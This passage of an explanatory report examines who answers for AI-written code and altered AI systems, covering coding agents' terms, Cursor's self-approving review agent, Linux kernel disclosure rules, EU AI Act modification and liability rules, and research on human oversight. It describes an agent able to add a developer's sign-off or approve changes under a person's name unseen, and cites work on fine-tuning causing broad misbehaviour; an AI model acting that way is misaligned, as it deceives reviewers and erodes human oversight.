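| Devin | Human review recommended | The Devin bot's | None found |
| Cursor | The agent may approve changes below a chosen risk level | Not documented, but a badge shows they came from Cursor | Explicit |
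| Claude Code | Advice to review, and in "auto mode" a block on merging changes that no person has approved | A note names the model as co-author, unless the user removes it | Explicit |

Fifteen of the 18 mechanisms that Farrag and Saber listed can block a change until a check takes place, but customers can switch off, leave off or bypass 13 of those 15. Even an active mechanism may require very little. For example, GitHub's automated workflows by default don't run on Copilot's pull requests until a person clicks a button, but that person doesn't need to have read the code.

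GitHub's terms for individual users tell them to review, test and validate output. Oddly, three documents for volume customers, who probably run the most agents, contain no such instruction. Farrag and Saber don't conclude that large customers are free of the duty, since other laws may impose it. They also didn't retrieve the Microsoft terms that one of these documents refers to.

The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it describes what companies published, not how they or their customers behave. A second reader of the four tools' documentation found nothing to contradict the study's main claim, that no documented record shows whether a user checked the output. This is somewhat reassuring, because five of the study's eight original claims that something was absent did not hold up when checked this way.

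### An approval that may not be a person's

Farrag and Saber's best example is Cursor. Its August 2026 terms make users responsible for evaluating any suggestion and for all the risks of using it. A separate clause covers a feature that runs generated code without anyone confirming it first. Users who turn it on are solely responsible for the results and for having safeguards, tests and monitoring in place.

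Cursor also offers an agent that can approve pull requests. A team sets the highest risk level that the agent may approve. The agent estimates the risk of each change and checks AI reviewers' findings. It can approve the change if the risk is within the limit and no reviewer has reported anything that needs a person. Cursor says in its documentation that this doesn't replace a full code review.

Suppose a team allows the agent to approve low-risk changes, and it approves one that breaks the payment page. Under the terms, the team was responsible for evaluating that change. Farrag and Saber don't argue that the agent's approval altered this. On an ordinary reading of the contract, people remain responsible for work they delegate, even to the provider's own software. The terms are therefore compatible with a product that lets the agent approve changes.

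In the records that the documents describe, an investigator can no longer use an approval to find out whether anyone on the team evaluated a change. The approval looks the same whether a developer studied the change or software gave it a low risk score.

GitHub's audit log has a field that marks an action as an agent's. But Cursor's automations initially run with the credentials of the person who set them up, and the collected documents don't establish whether GitHub would mark the automations' approvals as an agent's. An approval could therefore appear under the name of a developer who never saw the change. Anyone with a test repository could check whether this happens, but Farrag and Saber did not because they studied only documents.

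They go too far when they conclude that, seven months after a merge, the published record can't show who endorsed a change. They reason that the audit log keeps entries for 180 days and doesn't distinguish an approval from a comment. But GitHub shows on the pull request's page whether each reviewer approved, commented or asked for changes, and this normally stays there after the merge. A better criticism is that neither the log nor the page shows what the reviewer looked at.

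Software has merged changes without human review for years. A team might let a bot install every minor update of a library once the tests pass. A person wrote that rule, and anyone can read it to see why the bot acted. Cursor's agent instead judges the content of each change and records its judgement as an approval. On 1 September 2026 GitHub announced that its own AI reviewer could also approve changes if an administrator allows it, so Cursor is no longer the only example.

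Farrag and Saber suggest that providers list every mode in which their product approves or runs code by itself, and state what the user has to do in each one. This would be an easy improvement. A clause such as "you must inspect a sample of automatic approvals each month" would at least give a team a duty it could perform and document.

### What a sign-off certifies

Many open-source projects have had to write their own rules on AI because they accept code from strangers and can't rely on contracts with paying customers. The most closely watched rules are those of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

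Everyone who submits a change to the Linux kernel adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. With this line, they certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they wrote the contribution or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. The certificate doesn't cover whether the code works.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that AI agents must not add this line, because only a human can legally certify the statement. It also requires the human submitter to go beyond the certificate by reviewing all the AI-generated code, making sure it complies with the licence, and taking full responsibility for the contribution. A companion page, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, tells contributors not to submit anything they can't understand and defend. Maintainers, the developers in charge of each part of the kernel, may ask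 for an explanation or extra tests, or reject the change outright.

This comes much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than the providers' terms do. A named person has to explain the code to a forum that knows the subject, asks questions in public and can refuse the work. But the sign-off shares a weakness with Cursor's approvals. It is a line of ordinary text, so an agent with access to a developer's computer could add it in the developer's name, and nobody could tell from the line itself. The real check is the maintainers' questions, which someone who hasn't read the code will have trouble answering.

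Other projects have different rules. According to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026), the operating system NetBSD bans AI-generated code, while the graphics project Mesa accepts it from people who understand what they submit. A project can enforce a ban only against contributors who admit to using AI or whose code reveals it. Mesa's rule is easier to apply because a reviewer can ask about the code without having to prove where it came from.

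### What a label adds

Until recently, the kernel project also asked contributors to label AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" line. The label was meant to give reviewers and later investigators some information about how the code was made. Under the kernel's rules, the person who signs off takes full responsibility with or without the label.

Sasha Levin, a Linux kernel maintainer, submitted a change to version 6.15 without disclosing that a language model had written all of it, including the description. Other developers reviewed and tested the change, but it made the kernel slower. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, admitted that the review had been inadequate, partly because the change wasn't labelled as AI-generated, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews.

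Levin and the reviewers share the blame in this case. Levin put his name to the code and withheld a fact that the reviewers would have wanted to know. The reviewers could still read the whole change, and a label wouldn't have pointed to the slow part, though it might have made them more careful, as it did for the informed participants in Tang's experiment. Nobody seems to have argued that the model's provider should answer for the slowdown. That is unsurprising in a project where the person who signs off takes responsibility.

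At a summit in late 2025, Levin pressed for a written policy, and it appeared with Linux 7.0 in 2026 (It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*). At first, the label had to name the tool and the version of the model. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for this on the kernel mailing list (Corbet, 2026). Developers could find the changes a model had helped to write if a court found that its output infringed copyright, or if the model turned out to favour a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet couldn't say whether the label would ever prove useful for either purpose.

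Some developers disliked giving AI companies free advertising in the kernel's history. In July 2026, Corbet circulated a patch that shortened the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", and by September the documentation included it. But the shorter label serves neither purpose, because it no longer shows which model wrote the code.

Few people used the label anyway. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the news site LWN counted the label on 1,884 of 18,533 changes for version 7.3, or about 10%. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. If he is close, a reviewer can infer almost nothing from a missing label. At least one other maintainer had been deleting the labels before accepting changes.

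On 8 October 2026 the kernel's maintainers agreed to drop the requirement, and Levin posted a patch to remove it the next day. A week later, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described the removal as a proposal. The duties to review, sign off and take responsibility remain. The maintainers also suggested that contributors describe how they made a change in the accompanying message.

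When a developer proposed removing the label in an earlier discussion, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that it was already useful for many changes in his parts of the kernel. Pinchart (2026) joined a discussion about a more informative version that would show what the model had done, such as translating the description, writing tests or producing everything.

Dropping the label seems right if nobody will enforce it, because a rule that most people ignore misleads anyone who relies on it. But a description in the accompanying message has the same weakness. Torvalds has pointed out that the people who send careless AI-generated code don't label it.

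Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many servers, requires contributors to disclose their use of AI but forbids lines that name an AI as co-author or assistant, according to a passage from LWN that Pinchart quotes. Claude Code adds such a line by default, so its users have to change a setting before they contribute. Because projects' rules differ this much, it is impossible to measure the amount of AI-written code across them by counting labels.

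### Do developers still feel responsible?

The kernel's approach depends on people being willing to answer for code they didn't write. *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026) tested this with 30 participants. Each worked with an AI assistant that gave minimal help in one condition, made substantial suggestions in another and wrote the complete code in a third.

The more the assistant contributed, the less the participants felt that the code was theirs. They felt less responsible for it when the assistant made substantial suggestions or wrote everything than when it gave minimal help, though their sense of responsibility never disappeared. They were also less comfortable claiming ownership in front of technical reviewers when the assistant did more. But their willingness to accept accountability for software in real use and to describe how they had made the code stayed about the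 same in all three conditions.

This is mildly encouraging for projects that put responsibility on the submitter. But the participants only said what they would accept, and nothing had gone wrong. Camargo rightly notes that we would need evidence of how people behave after a failure, when accepting accountability may have bad consequences for them. With 30 participants, the study could also have missed a modest decline.

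*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar loss of ownership in an experiment with programming students. Those who used ChatGPT considered 45% of their submitted code their own, compared with 81% for those who worked without AI. Eleven of the 29 ChatGPT users would have named it as co-author or main author.

The students who used ChatGPT also performed better but retained less. If the same is true of professionals, the lower retention matters more for accountability than the feeling of ownership does. A developer can accept responsibility for a change in good faith and be unable to explain it three months later, when the maintainers ask why it made the kernel slower.

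## How does the law assign responsibility when a system is changed?

The kernel's rules and the providers' terms bind only the people who accept them. A patient who gets the wrong dose because of a clinic's software has accepted neither, so she has to rely on the law. The most relevant laws rarely mention prompts or weights. Under them, responsibility depends on what a change did, such as whether it gave a system a new purpose or made it more dangerous, and whoever made the change sometimes takes on the supplier's duties.

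The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include systems that sort job applications, decide who gets public benefits or assess whether a person can repay a loan, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. The bank's screening of company owners is probably not high-risk, because the Act's entry on credit covers people, not companies. Many of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them.

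| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| AI Act, duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, logging, human oversight and change of provider, for uses such as hiring, benefits and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| US guidance on banks' models | 17 April 2026, not binding |

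The Act treats older systems leniently. If a company starts using a CV-sorting system in November 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once somebody significantly changes the system's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This leniency spares companies from redoing old work, but it also gives them a reason not to fix a flawed system, since a major repair could trigger all the duties at once.

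### When the person who makes a change becomes the provider

According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on it, substantially modify it and it remains high-risk, or change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system.

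A prompt can be enough to change a system's purpose. For example, an employer might use a general-purpose chatbot through an API and write a system prompt that tells it to rank job applicants. On the plain wording of the article, the employer has given the system a high-risk purpose without changing any weights. The employer would then need technical documentation, a risk management system and a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Another company could fine-tune the same chatbot to write shorter product descriptions and take on none of these obligations.

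The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. Both are changes to code, but the definition does not exclude changes to prompts or weights.

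Suppose the office with the income limit decides who receives public benefits, and it edits its prompt to raise the limit from 30,000 to 35,000. The edit doesn't change the system's purpose, but it might make the system less accurate, and the Act requires accuracy. The office's legal position therefore depends on the results of tests run before and after the edit.

The recital also sets a lower threshold than the definition, because it covers changes that "may affect" compliance, while the definition requires that compliance is affected. Recitals guide courts but don't override articles, so an office could rely on the definition, though following the recital would be more cautious. CERRE's think-tank report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) notes that the AI Office, the Commission's body for the Act, was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and responsibilities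 along the supply chain.

The original provider has to help the new one. The Omnibus specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also adds fines for providers that refuse. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could put this restriction in its terms, and an employer who turned the chatbot into a high-risk system anyway would have a provider's duties without a right to this help.

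The exception is fair to suppliers, who can hardly vouch for a use they have forbidden, but less fair to job applicants, who didn't choose the chatbot. Another rule gives applicants some protection by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. The article doesn't explain how this rule fits with the exception.

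Article 25 contains little about changes made by a deployer's suppliers. If the company behind a hosted model replaces the version behind an alias, the employer still has to make sure that its hiring system complies, even though it changed nothing itself. The employer therefore has a strong reason to pin the version and to have the written agreement require notice of changes.

Moving a decision from a model into code may take it out of the Act. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and one of its recitals excludes software that only executes rules defined solely by people. If an office replaces its model with the line "if income > 30000: reject", the exclusion probably applies even if a model wrote the line, because the office chose the rule. The rules that GPT-5.2 devised for picking company founders are a harder case because no person chose them. An applicant might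 care more about a hidden preference in those rules than about who wrote them, so putting the rules in code should not by itself settle the question of responsibility.

### Changes approved in advance

After a substantial modification, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using it. The European Commission's *Article 43* page includes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, whose changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

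For the benefits office, the provider might write that the income limit can move between 25,000 and 40,000 as long as each new version passes a stated test on past cases. Raising the limit to 35,000 would then fit the plan. A sentence such as "the system will adapt to new data" would cover almost any change and could not have been tested beforehand. The recital supports a narrow reading because it requires the changes to have been assessed at the time of the first assessment.

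The exception suits bounded edits better than open-ended training. A provider can describe a range of income limits but not unexpected side effects, such as the broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues got from training on insecure code. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which doesn't have to involve changing weights. A harness that rewrites its own instructions, like the one in the credit-screening simulation, could therefore qualify. Akhtyamov maps his design onto these provisions, but no supervisor has reviewed the mapping.

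The law firm Hogan Lovells considers it unclear how the exception works together with the separate rules on medical devices (*Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*).

A new conformity assessment is also a limited check, because for most listed uses, including hiring and benefits, the provider carries it out without an outside body. Article 43 is not among the postponed parts of the Act, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It has little practical effect yet, because the requirements that an assessment checks don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

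### Why the threshold for models counts computation

General-purpose models have their own rules, whatever anyone uses them for. Their providers must, among other things, document the model for companies that build on it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, reads the Act as silent on who has to comply after somebody fine-tunes such a model. The Commission answered the question in guidelines in July 2025. If C is the computation used to train the original model and M the computation used to modify it, the modifier becomes a provider when

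M > C/3

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a modifier will become a provider only in exceptional circumstances. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has duties only for the modification. The threshold never applies to the original provider, whose later training counts as part of the same model's life (Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025)).

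The adapter for detecting hateful language mentioned earlier took 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. If that processor ran at a constant 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would have performed about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The lower of the two fallback thresholds is 3.3 × 10²² operations, about 770 times as many.

A prompt edit involves no training, so M is zero and the edit can never reach the threshold. A longer prompt requires more computation each time the model runs, but this doesn't count towards M because it isn't used to modify the model. The same is true of changes to the harness.

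According to Freshfields, the Commission uses the amount of computation in a modification as a sign that it has significantly changed a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Computation is easy to count, and a high threshold spares thousands of small developers from paperwork meant for a handful of large companies. But computation is a poor sign of changes in behaviour, because Betley and colleagues altered behaviour broadly with only 6,000 examples. The guidelines tell companies how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation of it.

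Someone who modifies a model but stays below the threshold may still be the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. For example, an employer who fine-tunes a model for an hour to rank job applicants is not the provider of a new model, but may well be the provider of a high-risk system.

### A ban that depends on how hard the change is

One new rule does distinguish between kinds of change. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system has another purpose still breaks the ban if the provider lacks adequate safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". The Omnibus gives examples of safeguards in the weights (training the model to refuse), the prompt (safe prompt design) and the code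 (filters on the output).

A provider can't blame the user alone if a cleverly worded request is enough to get the images, but it has a much better defence if the user has to retrain the model first. But the Act doesn't define "significant", and some fine-tuning is quick and cheap. A court could reasonably decide that such a small effort isn't significant, even though it changes the weights. Deployers who use a system for this purpose break the ban whatever method they use.

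### What the logs have to contain

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. These include events relevant to identifying a substantial modification, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* shows.

For most systems, the article doesn't list what a log entry must contain. Its purpose suggests that an entry should include the prompt and model version behind each decision, and a sensible provider would record both without waiting for a standard.

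Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law requires longer. People have much longer than that to bring a claim. If an applicant learns after a year that an edited prompt made the system treat her district unfairly, the office may already have lawfully deleted the evidence.

### Liability for defective software

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The damage can be death, injury, harm to private property or the loss of private data.

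Purely financial loss and discrimination are not enough by themselves, so the student who can't enrol because of Camargo's division by zero and the applicant whom a bank wrongly rejects would need another legal basis for a claim. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made some of those claims easier to prove.

Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it makes a change, authorises or consents to somebody else's change, or is able to supply updates. Normally it can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. The provider of a hosted model can change the model at any time, so it will rarely be able to use this defence.

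Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. Where product safety law doesn't define "substantial", a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that wasn't foreseen in the original risk assessment, and creates or increases a danger.

Suppose a company sells clinics an assistant that suggests doses. One clinic deletes the system prompt's instruction to ask about kidney disease, and a patient receives an overdose. The clinic looks like the new manufacturer, because its edit increased the danger and the company may not have foreseen it. But if the company gave customers a way to edit the prompt, it may have consented to the edit, which would put the change within the company's control. The directive doesn't settle whether providing an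 editing feature amounts to consent. A company can avoid this question by locking the lines that matter for safety.

A person who modified a product can also escape liability if the defect is in a part that the modification didn't affect. This is easiest to show for code, where a programmer who changed how the assistant prints its reports can point out that the dose calculation hasn't changed. An edit to a prompt or to the weights can affect any answer, so the clinic would need tests to show that its edit didn't affect the dose calculation.

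### Evidence and presumptions

An injured patient can't inspect the assistant herself. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, while protecting trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction or the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm. A recital mentions products that lack the logging the law requires, so once the AI Act's duties apply, poor logging could help the patient win.

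If the technology is so complex that she still faces excessive difficulties in proving her case, she only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it would need records of which prompt, model and code were in use that day. Claims can generally arise for up to ten years after the product went on the market, so the company has a financial reason to keep those records for longer than six months.

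The company also can't use a contract to limit this liability toward an injured person, so a $100 cap like the one in Anthropic's consumer terms would not apply to that person's claim.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. Claimants will rely on their own country's law, and these laws may differ on some points, such as whether a manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The 1985 directive continues to apply to products already on the market by the December 2026 deadline. But a later update can bring an old product under the new rules, because a recital treats a substantially modified product as newly released when it is changed.

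### American guidance that leaves out language models

From 2011, banks in the United States followed a guidance letter on the risks of their models, known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers statistical, economic and financial methods that turn data into estimates, such as a formula that predicts whether a borrower will default. It recommends testing models before use, monitoring them afterwards, and "effective challenge", meaning criticism by independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed.

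A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", and the main text excludes simple rule-based software. If an American bank used a language model to read ownership documents and a line of code to compare each stake with 30%, neither part would be covered. A traditional credit score would be. Moving the threshold from the prompt to the code therefore doesn't change whether the system is covered.

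There is a case for the exclusion because the guidance relies heavily on comparing estimates with later outcomes, which suits a model that predicts defaults much better than one that summarises documents. Rules for agents written in early 2026 might also have become outdated quickly. But banks can buy these systems now, and the replacement guidance isn't ready. The agencies promised to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to Davis Polk's *Visual memo*. As of 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

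The guidance still calls on banks to choose suitable controls for the tools it excludes, and agencies can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. But agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, even for the models it does cover. The guidance doesn't shift responsibility to a vendor or to the employee who edited a prompt. A bank that buys a model remains responsible for understanding and monitoring it, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

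Other laws still apply. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, with no exception for lenders that use AI.

### What courts have decided

In May 2025, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist checked the claim and never published it. The court found that a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings, and that Walters had not shown negligence or damages.

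A Canadian tribunal reached the opposite result in a smaller case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, and the tribunal remarked that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

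The two decisions are compatible. Air Canada was informing its own customer about its own fares, and he had good reason to rely on the answer. OpenAI supplied a general-purpose tool, with warnings, to someone who didn't believe its output. A deployer that gives a chatbot a narrow official job is therefore likely to be closer to Air Canada's position than to OpenAI's. Neither decision binds courts elsewhere, and neither dealt with who had changed a prompt, a model or code. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

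In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that people in her position can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A deployer that can rerun its system on altered applications could provide such an explanation, but a list of weights would clearly not meet the court's standard.

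### Does required human oversight improve decisions?

The AI Act relies heavily on people to catch problems that its other rules don't prevent. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, notice faults, and override or stop it. The article's text, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Farrag and Saber note that nothing in the Act's classification makes coding agents high-risk, so these articles don't by themselves require anyone to review generated code.

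Knowing about automation bias may not protect people from it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The participants were trained professionals doing their own job, which is close to what Article 26 requires.

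In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the law's explicit mention of this bias. They argue that the Act makes providers mainly responsible for enabling awareness of it, although its causes also lie in the deployer's workplace. The criticism is fair, because a provider can display a warning but can't give an overseer more than thirty seconds for each case.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Most of the experiments predate current models, which are stronger at many tasks, so adding a person may now reduce accuracy more often.

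The best evidence in favour comes from a real failure in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen calls about child abuse see a risk score for each case. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that a technical fault had caused errors in some of the scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They were used to making these decisions themselves, and they had other information, including what the caller had said, which an overseer who sees only the model's summary would lack.

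Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He also warned that requiring oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets agencies blame the overseer. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, also objects that many people regard oversight as a panacea.

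It is still useful to keep a person involved, because an overseer can stop a system that has plainly gone wrong and an applicant can ask a person to reconsider. But a deployer shouldn't count on an overseer to catch errors until it has measured how many the overseer catches, for example by planting mistakes. Articles 14 and 26 don't expressly require such a test.

Under EU data protection law, the rules on automated decisions can already apply when a human formally makes the final decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The rules therefore still cover the agency when a bank employee approves whatever the score suggests.
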